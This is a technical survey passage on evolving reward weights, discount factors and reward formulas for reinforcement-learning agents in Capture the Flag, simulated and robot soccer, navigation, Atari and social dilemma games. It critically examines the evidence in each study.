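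Papers on similar systems describe their rules more clearly. In DeepMind's later soccer work, *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019), which also evolved separate discount factors, an agent became eligible to copy another when its expected win rate against that agent fell below 47%. *Sample Factory* (Petrenko, Huang and colleagues, 2020) trained eight agents to fight duels in the video game Doom, using a setup modeled on FTW. An agent copied the best one if its win rate was less than half the best agent's. Separately, every five million frames, the system randomly changed the settings of the bottom 70% of agents, including their reward weights, so an agent could try a new reward without giving up its own network.

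The Doom work also shows why the fitness measure may have to change with the opponents. Against the game's scripted opponents, agents soon won every match, so Petrenko and colleagues used the number of kills as the fitness instead. When the agents played each other, winning was enough as a measure of fitness. The best agent trained this way then played 100 matches against the best one trained on scripted opponents, winning 78, losing 3 and drawing 19. Both populations had evolving reward weights, so this result supports training against other learners but doesn't show that evolving the reward helps.

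### How the weights changed

Mutation in Capture the Flag was gentle. If the 13 weights change independently, the chance that at least one of them changes when an agent copies another is

$$1 - 0.95^{13} \approx 0.49.$$

In about half of all cases, then, the copying agent ended up with an exact copy of the other's reward table. On average, 0.65 weights changed per copy. If increases and decreases are equally likely, a given weight goes up once in 40 copies on average. Doubling it takes four increases, since $1.2^4 \approx 2.07$.

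The weights nevertheless changed a lot. Jaderberg and colleagues plot three of them during training. Early on, agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this weight fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty when the opponents captured a flag both doubled. A plausible explanation is that beginners must first learn to pick up the flag, and once all the agents can do it, matches depend more on stopping the other side.

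The agents' behaviour changed over the same period. They learned early to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Following a teammate became common about halfway through training and then mostly disappeared, and defending the home base became more common toward the end, as the penalty for opposing captures grew. The team found these behaviours by automatically sorting two-second stretches of play into 32 groups. The timing is consistent with the larger penalty leading agents to defend, but opponents were also getting better at capturing flags, which makes defence more useful under any reward that penalizes captures. Testing the penalty's effect would require training agents with that weight held fixed and everything else the same.

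### Testing the evolved reward

The team compared the FTW agent with simpler versions. An agent that trained against copies of itself, rewarded only for the match result, never improved. One that trained the same way but was rewarded with Quake points became competent, but levelled off below strong human players. The full FTW agent became much stronger than those players. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's own summary of the work, shows it overtaking average humans after about 100,000 games and strong humans after about 180,000.

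This does not show that the evolved reward was responsible, since the FTW agent also had a population to train with, hyperparameters tuned by PBT, and a different network. That network has a "temporal hierarchy", in which one part of its memory updates at every step and another updates more slowly. Comparing two intermediate versions isolates the effect of the reward. Both had a simpler network, a population of 30 and hyperparameters tuned by PBT, but one used fixed Quake points and the other evolved its reward weights.

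Jaderberg and colleagues report exact figures for these versions on fetch, a variant of the game with no opponents, in which two copies of an agent collect as many flags as they can. The agents had trained only on Capture the Flag.

| Agent | Trained with | Reward | Temporal hierarchy | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with Quake points | copies of itself | fixed | no | 9 |
| PBT with Quake points | population | fixed | no | 14 |
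| FTW without temporal hierarchy | population | evolved | no | 23 |
| Full FTW | population | evolved | yes | 37 |

Replacing the fixed points with evolved weights raised the score from 14 to 23 flags (64%). This is the most direct evidence that evolving the reward helped. Adding the temporal hierarchy then raised the score by another 14 flags, more than the evolved reward did. Each figure is an average for one version of the agent, with no measure of how much it would vary if the team retrained the whole population.

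Fetch also differs from what the fitness measured, since it tests navigation and teamwork but not defence. Agents trained on fetch itself, with a simple reward of 1 for picking up or capturing a flag, did even better than agents whose reward had evolved for a different task. The fetch-trained agents collected 30 flags without the temporal hierarchy and 44 with it.

Even the comparison between 14 and 23 flags involves two changes. Quake points leave out seven of the 13 events, while the evolved table started with a weight for every event, including five penalties. Some of the gain may have come from adding those seven events rather than from evolving the weights. Testing agents with fixed weights of $+1$ or $-1$ for all 13 events would have separated the two explanations, but the team doesn't list such agents among its comparisons.

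### Matches against people

The main test against humans used 40 people who had experience with first-person games. They played in groups of eight, on maps that neither they nor the agents had seen. Teams were random mixtures of humans and agents, and the players could not communicate and did not know which of the others were human. On average, a team of two humans captured 16 fewer flags per game than a team of two FTW agents. Humans beat two agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams won 5% of the time.

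Synced gives the ratings as about 1,600 for the FTW agents, 1,300 for strong humans and 1,050 for average ones. By the team's formula, a gap of 300 points means two FTW agents should beat two strong humans about 97% of the time. The strong humans were the top 20% of the participants, or about eight people, and none had practised much on this version of the game.

Two professional games testers had longer to practise, and they could talk to each other. They first played a pair of FTW agents on a single complex map that the agents had not trained on. After six hours they could win consistently by learning the agents' preferred routes, drawing maps, and coordinating their runs to avoid those routes. This approach stopped working when the map changed every game. After a total of twelve hours of practice, the testers won 25% of these games and drew 6.3%.

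Some of the agents' advantage came from speed and accuracy. They hit 80% of the opponents they tried to tag, while humans hit 48%, and they typically attempted a tag 258 milliseconds after an opponent came into view, compared with 559 milliseconds for humans. Humans had a sharper picture and finer controls, and were better at long range. When the team reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level without retraining them, the agents still won more often than humans. For the 2019 publication, the team also trained new agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds. Jaderberg and colleagues report in the DeepMind summary that strong humans won 21% of their games against these agents, and the professional testers won 30%.

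These matches show that the whole system produced very good agents that could cope with unfamiliar maps and teammates. The matches are weaker evidence about the evolved reward weights, because no human played against an otherwise identical agent with fixed weights.

### Rewards, settings and networks that spread together

When one FTW agent copies another, it takes the reward table, the hyperparameters and the network together. A reward table can therefore spread because it is good, because it came with a good learning rate, or because its agent had learned a useful skill long before, under different reward weights. The burn-in period allows 1,000 games for a changed reward to show an effect, but that is about 0.2% of an agent's training, so the search would probably discard a reward whose benefits take longer to appear.

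Copying networks can help even if the hyperparameters never change. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) describes PBT as replacing unlucky agents with luckier ones, and reports that this alone can improve performance significantly. In their 2017 experiments on three-dimensional mazes, Jaderberg and colleagues tried copying only the networks and, separately, tuning only the hyperparameters. Doing both together worked best. They also trained new agents from the start with the hyperparameters PBT had reached by the end, and these agents did worse than those from the full procedure.

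*Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of copying in groups of eight language models trained to solve puzzles. When the starting settings were poorly chosen, models that trained independently averaged 40.9% on a held-out test. The average was 70.1% with copying but no mutation, and 76.4% with both, so copying alone accounted for more than four fifths of the gain. When the starting settings were well tuned, mutation did not improve the average, which was 77.7% with copying alone and 77.6% with both.

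On another set of tasks, Xu and colleagues combined the final settings of the eight models into one fixed configuration and trained eight fresh models with it. These models did better than models with the original settings but worse than the population in which the settings had evolved. The settings included learning rates and batch sizes but no reward weights, so the experiment can't show how much evolved rewards contribute in a game.

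The same test would be straightforward for the FTW agents. It would train three groups of agents from scratch with the same hyperparameters, one on the final reward table, one on the recorded sequence of tables, and one on Quake points. Jaderberg and colleagues report no such test. Their comparison with fixed Quake points supports evolving the weights during training, but not the claim that the final 13 weights are a good reward on their own.

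## Simulated soccer: evolving weights and time horizons

In Capture the Flag, every event had its own evolved weight, but all events shared one discount factor. DeepMind's soccer work evolved both a weight and a discount factor for each reward. Liu and colleagues used a two-against-two game with simulated physics. Each player is a sphere with two fixed arms and a box for a head. It can accelerate, turn and jump, and it kicks by spinning so that an arm hits the ball. It acts 20 times a second. A match ends at the first goal or after 45 seconds.

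### Reward channels with separate discount factors

The internal reward has four parts, or channels:

- a reward when the player's team scores
- a penalty when it concedes
- a reward for the player's speed toward the ball
- a reward for the ball's speed toward the opponents' goal

The two speed rewards are shaping rewards. The reward for running at the ball never goes below zero, so a player could collect it repeatedly by backing away and running in again. The early bicycle reward had the same flaw. The team expected the speed rewards to cause bad behaviour if their weights were wrong, and used the outer loop to find good weights.

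The inner loop trains each policy to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{4} \alpha_j \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma_j^{\,t} \, r_j(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the weight of channel $j$, $\gamma_j$ is its discount factor, and $H$ is the length of the match. The average also covers the choice of teammates and opponents.

A discount factor of $\gamma$ gives a time horizon of roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. At 20 steps a second, a discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of half a second, and 0.999 gives 50 seconds, slightly more than a match. Suppose a goal is worth 1 and running at the ball earns 0.01 per step. A player can chase the ball for the next ten seconds (200 steps), or it can wait in a good position for a pass that leads to a goal at the end of that time.

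| Discount factors | Value of chasing | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for both rewards | 0.10 | 0.0000000007 | chase |
| 0.999 for both rewards | 1.81 | 0.82 | chase |
| 0.9 for chasing, 0.999 for goals | 0.10 | 0.82 | wait |

If both horizons are short, the goal is too far away to matter. If both are long, the small bonuses add up to more than the goal. Cutting the bonus to 0.001 would also solve this case with a single discount factor of 0.999, since chasing would then be worth only 0.18. But with a short horizon, the network that estimates future rewards also has to predict the player's running only half a second ahead, which should be easier to learn.

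Mixed horizons can also make an agent's choices inconsistent over time. With a bonus of 0.1, chasing is worth 1.0 and the player chases. Five seconds earlier, the same chase would have been worth about 0.00003 and the goal 0.74, so the player would have planned to wait. A single discount factor prevents this reversal because both values shrink in proportion. With separate discount factors, choosing the action with the highest estimated value also no longer guarantees a better policy, as Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) note in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, a later study with more complex players.

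### How the weights and horizons changed

The 2019 population had 32 agents, and the system picked four at random for each match. Wins and losses updated the agents' Elo ratings, which served as their fitness. Weak agents copied strong ones much as in Capture the Flag, except that the weak agent took each of the strong agent's settings with probability one half and otherwise kept its own.

The weight on the reward for running at the ball soon fell relative to the others. That reward's time horizon shortened once the agents had learned to move, while the horizons of the other three reward channels lengthened. The penalty for conceding fell toward zero early in training and rose again near the end. Liu and colleagues interpret this as agents learning to score first and to defend later. The penalty for conceding also grew during training for the Capture the Flag agents.

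These curves may partly reflect luck. The team repeated one experiment three times to see which settings evolved consistently. It names two, a learning rate and a setting that keeps the agent's actions varied, and neither is a reward weight.

Separate channels made learning faster but did not clearly produce better players. Against a fixed set of evaluation teams, agents with separate channels took 15 billion steps to reach an average lead of 0.2 goals, while similar agents without them took 35 billion. The agents without separate channels were ahead by the end of training, but in a tournament between the trained populations, an agent with separate channels had the highest Elo rating.

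The team compared agents with and without shaping rewards, but all the agents with shaping rewards also had evolving weights. The experiments therefore show that the shaping rewards helped early learning, but they don't show how well good fixed weights would have done.

### From chasing the ball to passing

Early in training, both teammates ran straight at the ball and crowded around it. Later they ran at it less directly and spread out more. The overall rate of passing stayed flat, but passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, until they were as frequent as interceptions over the same distance. None of the four channels rewards a pass directly.

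To test for teamwork, the researchers gave one player the ball, put two opponents in front of it, and placed a teammate on the left or the right. They counted passes and interceptions in the first five seconds, over 100 episodes, for two versions of the same agent. Each cell below gives the counts for both teammate positions.

| Steps of training | Successful passes | Interceptions |
|---|---|---|
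| 5 billion | 0 and 31 | 100 and 90 |
| 80 billion | 76 and 56 | 24 and 27 |

At 5 billion steps, the player with the ball typically tried to dribble past the opponents, regardless of where its teammate stood. By 80 billion steps, it passed to the side where its teammate was, and in one example the teammate passed the ball back.

The falling weight on ball chasing fits this change, but more practice and better opponents could also explain it, as with defending in Capture the Flag.

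### Agents that beat one another in a cycle

The evaluation teams came from a tournament of a million matches between ten differently trained teams. Three of these teams formed a cycle in which A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A.

Elo ratings, however, placed B first of the ten teams with 1,084, while C had 1,069 and A came fifth with 1,016. From these ratings, Liu and colleagues calculate that B should beat A 62% of the time, although the standard formula gives about 60%. B actually won only 40.3% of its matches against A.

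One rating per team cannot represent a cycle, because a team can earn a high rating from other opponents and still lose to a particular rival. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the exact condition. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that $i$ beats $j$. Elo ratings can reproduce these probabilities only if, for every three players,

$$\log\frac{p_{AB}}{p_{BA}} + \log\frac{p_{BC}}{p_{CB}} + \log\frac{p_{CA}}{p_{AC}} = 0.$$

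If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, all three terms are positive, so no set of ratings can fit.

This happens in well-known games too. Balduzzi and colleagues compared two versions of the Go program AlphaGo, here called A and B, with the rival program Zen. A beat B 70% of the time, B beat Zen every time, and Zen beat A 60% of the time. Elo ratings gave the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) lists StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II as games with cycles, but adds that a simple ranking still seems to hold for many players.

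Cycles are a particular problem for population-based training because it copies members of the population. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. All three have the same average result. If the population gains a second copy of C, B's average rises because B now has two opponents it can beat, and A's average falls, even though neither A nor B has changed. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) similarly proves that when such cycles exist, long-run Elo ratings depend on how often each pair of players meets.

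Balduzzi and colleagues' remedy is Nash averaging. It starts from a table $M$ that holds the log-odds of each agent beating each other agent. Two imaginary managers each choose a mix of agents, and each wants a mix that beats the other's. At a Nash equilibrium, neither can do better by switching to a different mix. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly, $p^*$. An agent's score is its expected result against this mix:

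$$n = M p^*.$$

In the cycle of three, the mix gives each agent a weight of one third. Adding a copy of C splits C's third into two sixths, and every score stays at zero. If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight. For the ten soccer teams, only A, B and C had weights above zero, so Liu and colleagues used them as the evaluation teams. This is why separate channels could rank best by Elo in one tournament but perform only moderately against these three teams.

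Nash averaging has weaknesses as a fitness measure. All agents with a positive weight tie for the best score, so the method cannot rank them. Scores can also jump after a tiny change in results. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, three agents in a cycle tie at zero while the first one's overall advantage slowly grows. When that advantage passes a threshold, the mix switches entirely to the first agent, and the second agent's score drops at once from 0 to about −1.5. An important style of play also cannot affect the scores if no agent in the table uses it.

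### Humanoid players and three stages of training

The 2021 study, published in *Science Robotics* in 2022, kept the two-against-two format but replaced the simple bodies with simulated humanoids that have 56 controllable joint movements. A population that starts from random movements has little chance of learning to run, dribble and pass from match results, so Liu and colleagues split training into three stages.

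1. **Movement.** Separate policies learned to imitate short clips from about 1 hour and 45 minutes of motion-capture recordings of human footballers. The team then trained one network to reproduce all of these movements. This network stayed fixed from then on and turned a general movement command into joint movements.
2. **Drills.** Agents practised following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking to a target. Population-based training starts here, with a separate population for each drill and the drill score as the fitness. In the dribbling drill, for example, the score depends on how close the ball stays to a moving target, and the evolved shaping rewards include the player's speed toward the ball.
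3. **Matches.** A population of 16 agents played full games, with two copies of one agent against two copies of another. A penalty discouraged behaviour far from what the best drill agents had learned. Population-based training tuned the reward weights, their discount factors, and the influence of each drill.

In the match stage, Nash averaging replaced Elo as the fitness measure. It was computed over a 16×16 table of results, in which older results gradually counted for less. The agent with the lowest fitness copied one chosen at random. Ties at the top did little harm because the procedure only had to find the weakest agent, but a sudden jump in the scores could still have made it replace a good agent.

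The match rewards were similar to those of 2019, except that only the teammate closest to the ball earned a reward for running toward it. This removed one incentive for both players to chase the ball. Players still crowded around it for about the first day of training, then began to divide the work, with one going for the ball while the other often ran upfield. After 80 billion steps, or six weeks, about 6% of touches were passes, and about 40% of those passes travelled more than 10 metres. Match results and evolved weights do not fully explain this division of labour, because the designers had also changed the reward by hand.

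### When more rewards made the players worse

To test whether rewarding teamwork directly would help, the researchers added a reward for kicking the ball toward a teammate and another for spreading out to control more of the pitch. They then compared four versions of the system, training three populations of 16 agents for each.

| Version | Result |
|---|---|
| Drills and the standard shaping rewards | best in all three populations |
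| The same, plus two teamwork rewards | good, but generally worse |
| Drills, with rewards only for goals | very poor; players could score but not get up after a fall |
| Shaping rewards, without drills | poor; players rolled along the ground or hit the ball with their hands |

The players with teamwork rewards ran, got up and controlled the ball about as well as the standard players, but the ball's average speed toward the opponents' goal was about 30% lower. Liu and colleagues suggest that the rewards conflicted with each other. They also report that population-based training seemed to work less well with the larger number of settings, possibly because 16 agents were too few.

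An ideal search could have avoided this problem by setting the two new weights to almost zero, which would have recovered the standard reward. But the actual search had to tune other settings too. The standard version has 13 numbers to tune: four reward weights, four discount factors, four drill weights, and one setting for the drills' overall influence. The two new rewards each add a weight and a discount factor, for a total of 17, in addition to learning rates and similar settings. Each agent has only one fitness score, which does not show which settings helped it.

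Mutation is also slow to remove an unwanted reward. With the 2019 study's settings, an agent's lineage could go through at most about 120 rounds of copying in 50 billion training frames. Each round had a 10% chance of changing a given weight by 20%, so the weight would change about 12 times. Reducing a weight to a tenth of its value takes about ten decreases of that size, with few increases in between. The search therefore depends heavily on the agents' random starting weights. If each weight could only be high or low, 16 agents could cover all 16 combinations of four weights, but at most a quarter of the 64 combinations of six. Mixing settings between agents creates new combinations, but agents with good combinations still have to win enough matches to spread them.

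The explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it with a larger population. The 2019 soccer study used 32 agents, and Jaderberg and colleagues used 30 to 80 in the reinforcement-learning experiments in their original paper on population-based training. Repeating the teamwork experiment with 64 agents would help separate the two explanations. If the extra rewards still hurt performance, conflicting incentives would be the more likely cause.

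### Reward weights in later robot work

Some later researchers kept evolving the reward and made it easier to tune. In *DexPBT*, Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues (2023) trained simulated robot arms with four-fingered hands to grasp, throw and turn objects, and used population-based training to tune the reward along with other settings. The robot earns rewards in stages, first for reaching the object, then for lifting it, then for moving it to the target. Only one of these main rewards is active at a time, so changing one weight interferes less with the others. If the lifting and moving rewards were active together, the robot might slide the object to the edge of the table nearest the target and then stop trying to lift it, to avoid dropping it.

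The reward for reaching also pays only for new progress:

$$r_{\text{reach}} = \alpha_{\text{reach}} \max(d_{\text{closest}} - d,\, 0).$$

Here $d$ is the hand's distance from the object and $d_{\text{closest}}$ is the shortest distance so far in the attempt. The hand earns nothing for moving away and back, unlike under the soccer players' reward for running at the ball. Petrenko and colleagues found that population-based training beat ordinary training on all their tasks and was essential for the tasks with two arms. This result is for the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the evolved reward contributed.

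DeepMind stopped evolving the weights when it moved to real robots. In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained agents in simulation and ran them on 51-centimetre humanoids in one-against-one matches. The reward was a weighted sum with a single discount factor, and the team chose the weights through an "extensive hyperparameter search". The agent trained against earlier versions of itself rather than in a population. The robots walked 181% faster than they did with the hand-programmed controller. When tested on getting up and scoring within ten seconds, the robot succeeded 58% of the time in reality and 70% in simulation.

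Training was sometimes unstable, and Haarnoja and colleagues say that a population might have helped. But simulated wins would have been a risky fitness measure for some of the reward weights. The reward included a penalty for high torque in the knees and a reward for staying upright, both of which helped the policy work on the real robot. A search that counted only simulated wins could have weakened the penalty that protected the robot's knees if doing so won more matches.

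More recent soccer robots use something like reward channels, but the weights do not evolve. *Learning Vision-Driven Reactive Soccer Skills for Humanoid Robots* (2025) lists one weight per reward, including 15 for a goal, 500 for moving the ball closer to the goal, and −1,000 for a fall. It divides the rewards into groups and trains a separate value network for each group, which reduces interference between them and makes training more stable. *SkillX* (2026) uses a separate value network for each skill, such as dribbling or shooting, and a single policy that performs all the skills on a real robot.

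Imitation has also replaced some reward shaping. *Locomotion-Grounded Humanoid Soccer* (2026) describes a common method in which the robot first learns to copy a recorded human kick, and designers then add rewards for the ball and the target. The recording provides coordinated movements that the robot would rarely discover from task rewards alone, much as motion capture did for DeepMind's simulated players.

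## Evolving reward formulas, networks and drives

The Capture the Flag and soccer searches could change how much each event counted, but people had chosen the events. Other searches build more of the reward themselves by assembling a formula or program or by evolving a small neural network, so the reward can depend on combinations that nobody listed in advance.

### Formulas that change by mutation

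Genetic programming evolves expressions instead of lists of numbers. Each candidate is a tree with variables and constants at its leaves and operations at its internal nodes. Mutation replaces a randomly chosen subtree with a new random one, and crossover copies a subtree from one tree into another.

The hungry-thirsty domain shows how this works. Let $F$ be 1 when the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and let $T$ be 1 when it is thirsty and 0 otherwise. A search might produce these candidates:

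| Reward | How it arises | Hungry, not thirsty | Hungry and thirsty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F - 0.01$ | starting tree | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| $F - 0.05 \times T$ | mutation replaces 0.01 with $0.05 \times T$ | 0 | −0.05 |
| $F - 0.05 \times (T + 0.2)$ | crossover replaces $T$ with $T + 0.2$ from another tree | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| $F - (0.05 + T)$ | mutation changes × to + in $F - 0.05 \times T$ | −0.05 | −1.05 |

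Singh and colleagues searched exhaustively and found that fitness peaked at a thirst penalty of 0.04, with small negative rewards on ordinary steps. The crossover in the table produces a reward close to that one, two changes away from a reward that ignored thirst. But changing one symbol can also raise the penalty to 1, which would probably make the agent drink too much and eat too little.

Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, ran such a search on this domain. Each evaluation takes little compute, since it needs only some simulated lives on a 36-cell grid. When the evolved reward could use only hunger and thirst, it beat the best reward from the exhaustive search because it could take values between those the exhaustive search had tried. Adding the agent's two coordinates slowed the search for about ten generations, after which it found slightly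 better rewards. Adding up to four variables that held random numbers slowed progress relatively little.

The gains in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, the fuller paper by Niekum, Barto and Spector, were not always large. W. Langdon, who maintains a bibliography of genetic programming, notes that the improvement seems slight when the environment stays the same and larger when it changes or the agent's life is short. This fits Sorg and colleagues' argument that a reward found by search makes up for an agent's limits.

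These rewards can change which policy is best. In *Co-evolution of shaping rewards and meta-parameters in reinforcement learning*, Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya avoided this by evolving the learner's settings together with potential-based shaping rewards, which leave the best policy unchanged.

### Reward parameters for Google's robots

Google's robotics researchers fixed the reward's structure and searched over the numbers in it, including some that define what counts as an event. In *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018), a simulated robot learns either to reach a nearby goal or to follow a path through a building. Fitness is whether the robot reaches the goal in the first task, and the share of the path's waypoints it reaches in the second.

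The search tries random numbers first, then uses an optimizer called CMA-ES, which concentrates new candidates around those that did well. Each candidate takes about 12 hours to train for 5 million steps. Training 1,000 agents took 12 days, with up to 100 running at once. For reaching a goal, the search chose

$$R = -0.446 - 0.333\,d_{\text{goal}} - 0.120\,c - 0.153\,\omega + 0.671\,d_{\text{wall}} + 16.081\,g,$$

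where $d_{\text{goal}}$ and $d_{\text{wall}}$ are the distances to the goal and the nearest obstacle, $\omega$ is the turning speed, and $c$ and $g$ are 1 on a collision and on arrival.

This formula is easy to read but strange. The penalty for a collision is less than a third of the penalty for one ordinary step. If distances are in metres, a robot that stands still two metres from both its goal and the nearest obstacle gains 0.23 per step, or 115 over a 500-step episode before discounting, compared with 16 for reaching the goal. The search kept this reward because the agent it trained reached the goal in 90% of attempts, compared with 54% for a hand-tuned agent. The selection was based only on what the learner did after 5 million steps, not on which policy would be best under the formula.

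For path following, the search also chose the distance between waypoints (1.82 metres) and how close the robot had to get to a waypoint for it to count as reached (0.37 metres). Chiang and colleagues say the agents learned to follow paths well only after these distances became part of the search. In three new buildings, the agent produced by the search succeeded 98.7% of the time, against 88.3% for the hand-tuned agent, which kept twirling between forward and reverse although its sensor did not cover the area behind it. The gap was smaller for reaching a goal in new buildings, at 89% against 86.5%. The search also tuned the size of the networks after fixing the reward, so these comparisons do not isolate the reward's contribution.

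Faust, Francis and Mehta (2019), in *Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, applied the method to four simulated bodies, including a humanoid that had to walk and another that had to stand up. Each candidate reward was a set of three or four weights, for achievements such as speed, for effort, for impacts and for staying alive. The search picked new weights using a statistical model fitted to the results so far, not by mutation as the title suggests. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents. With one of the two learning algorithms, each agent trained for 2 million steps, and the walking humanoid did 489% better on distance travelled than when the team tuned only the learning settings. The advantage was much smaller on the simpler bodies.

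The weights are harder to interpret. For standing up, with height as the fitness, the search produced a survival weight of 0.97 with one algorithm and 0.02 with the other. In the standard version of this task, every episode has the same length, so the survival bonus adds the same amount to every policy's total and its weight hardly matters. The gap between the two weights is therefore weak evidence that the algorithms needed different rewards.

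### Symbolic rewards for MuJoCo and Atari

In *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020) evolved whole reward expressions for agents with deep neural networks. The expressions are trees with at most three layers of operations, drawn from 17 kinds that include sines, maximums and if-then choices. Mutation and crossover work as in the table above.

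The population has 50 members. In the main experiments on MuJoCo, a physics simulator, half were networks that evolution changed directly. The other half learned by gradient, each from its own symbolic reward, and all 50 shared one store of experience. Fitness was the total score at the end of an episode. The symbolic learners did not receive the task's ordinary step-by-step reward. They kept learning while their reward trees changed, so each new tree was not tested with a fresh agent and a full training run. One MuJoCo experiment took 150 million frames in total.

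The mixed population beat purely evolved networks on three of the four MuJoCo tasks. Populations of only symbolic learners did poorly on all four, so the evolved rewards helped the larger system but could not replace it. Symbolic learners did better in simple games. Sheikh and colleagues write that symbolic learners alone reached the maximum score in PixelCopter and Catcher, but in the caption for the same results they write that these learners solved the Atari games instead.

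Sheikh and colleagues used trees for their reward functions because people can read them. Their paper includes one from PixelCopter, a game in which the player steers a helicopter past blocks. This reward uses 22 operations on eight inputs, while the curiosity bonus they compared it with used networks with 5,634 parameters. They say the reward appears to rely on trigonometric functions of position, but they do not call it interpretable.

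The printed code can be simplified much further. Its last step returns the smaller of $a/10$ and $z$, where $a$ is the number that stands for the player's action, and $z$ is 1 if two intermediate values are equal and 0 otherwise. One of these values is never positive and the other is never negative, so they can be equal only if both are zero, and that requires $a = 0$. The whole reward is therefore

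$$R = \min(a/10,\ 0).$$

The helicopter's position has no effect. If the game numbers its actions 0 and 1, as is usual, the reward is always zero and the agent learns nothing from it. A learner that played well with this tree would have got its skill from something else, perhaps an earlier tree or selection among the learners. Checking this takes a few minutes and would be much harder with 5,634 parameters, but even a short formula can look meaningful when it isn't.

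### Rewards for regions of a Pong screen

*Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang, 2021) proposes a more general scheme in which mutation can change the reward at any time step. Taken literally, this scheme allows $2^{1000}$ possibilities, or about $10^{301}$, even if the reward is only 0 or 1 at each of 1,000 steps. An agent would also learn little from such a reward, because the situation at a given step can differ from game to game.

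Their experiment was far smaller. It divided the Pong screen into three regions: behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles and behind the agent's paddle. Each candidate reward function gives 0 or 1 when the ball is in a given region, so there are only eight possible functions. The search started with three and trained an agent on each for a million steps per round. After each round, it dropped the worst reward function for each of three goals (winning points, losing points and keeping the ball in play) and added two new ones.

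| Goal | Surviving reward | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 100 | ball behind the opponent |
| Losing | 000 | nothing |
| Long rallies | 110 | ball anywhere except behind the agent |

The reward for long rallies equals a constant reward of 1 minus a penalty for letting the ball past, so it trains the agent to defend, even though it also rewards ending a rally by scoring. Agents trained with it kept the ball in play longer than those rewarded on every step until somebody scored, averaging 187 against 155 on the team's measure. The zero reward survived as the way to lose because an agent that learns nothing loses nearly every point, and several other rewards did equally badly.

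An agent trained with the winning reward averaged 337 points per test, slightly fewer than the 361 for an agent rewarded only when it scored. The second agent was less steady and scored no points in one test partway through training. Muszyński and colleagues had only eight candidate rewards, so they could train an agent on each and compare them directly, without needing evolution. The experiment doesn't show that the method would work at the scale of individual time steps.

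### Why selfish selection fails in two dilemma games

These searches scored each reward by how well its own agent performed. This approach fails when an agent's best move harms the group. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind studied two games with this conflict in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, with five players and 1,000 steps per episode.

In Cleanup, players earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect in a field. Waste builds up in a separate body of water, and apples grow more slowly as it accumulates. They stop growing when the waste passes a certain level, and each episode starts above that level, so somebody has to leave the field and clean the water, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby and never return to a bare patch. Picking quickly earns a player more at first but leaves fewer apples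 for everyone later. In both games, a player can fine another player 50 by giving up 1 of their own reward.

Suppose that a player who cleans gives up 10 apples it could have picked, and that each cleaning gives all five players, including the cleaner, 4 more apples each. If everyone cleans, each player gains $5 \times 4 - 10 = 10$. But a player who stops cleaning keeps 10 apples and loses only 4, a net gain of 6 whatever the others do. An internal reward for cleaning therefore lowers the agent's score, and a search that selects agents by their own scores will remove it, even though a population full of agents with this reward would do far better than one without it.

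One solution is to choose who plays with whom. If cleaners meet only cleaners, they gain 10 each while a group of non-cleaners gains nothing, so selection favours cleaning. Biologists call a related idea the green beard effect, in which altruists recognize one another by a visible sign, though this works only if the sign reliably indicates altruism.

### One reward network for the whole group

Wang and colleagues found another solution that works with random groups. An agent's internal reward is its own score plus an intrinsic reward from a tiny neural network:

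$$r_i = r_i^{E} + \mathbf{v}^{\top} \max(0,\ \mathbf{W}^{\top}\mathbf{f}_i + \mathbf{b}).$$

Here $r_i^E$ is what player $i$ earned from the game, and $\mathbf{f}_i$ holds one number for each of the five players, with player $i$'s own number first. The network has two hidden units, so evolution sets only 14 numbers in $\mathbf{W}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{v}$.

Players rarely pick apples at exactly the same moment, so the inputs cannot simply be their current rewards. In the "retrospective" version, each input is a fading total of what a player has earned,

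$$e_j^t = 0.975\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^{E,t},$$

in which an apple counts half as much after about 27 steps. The "prospective" version uses each player's own estimate of its future reward instead.

The search keeps policies and reward networks in separate populations:

1. It draws five policies at random from a population of 50, and one reward network from the other population.
2. The five agents play an episode. They all use the same reward network, but each sees itself as the first player.
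3. Each agent learns from its own internal reward.
4. A policy's fitness is its own running average score from the game. The reward network's fitness is based on the total score of all five players.
5. After a burn-in of 4 million steps (4,000 episodes), weak policies copy strong ones, and weak reward networks separately copy strong ones. Mutation adds or subtracts 0.1 from a reward network's numbers.

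Mutation adds to a number instead of multiplying it, so the number can change sign, turning a liking for other players' success into a dislike. This could not happen in the Capture the Flag search.

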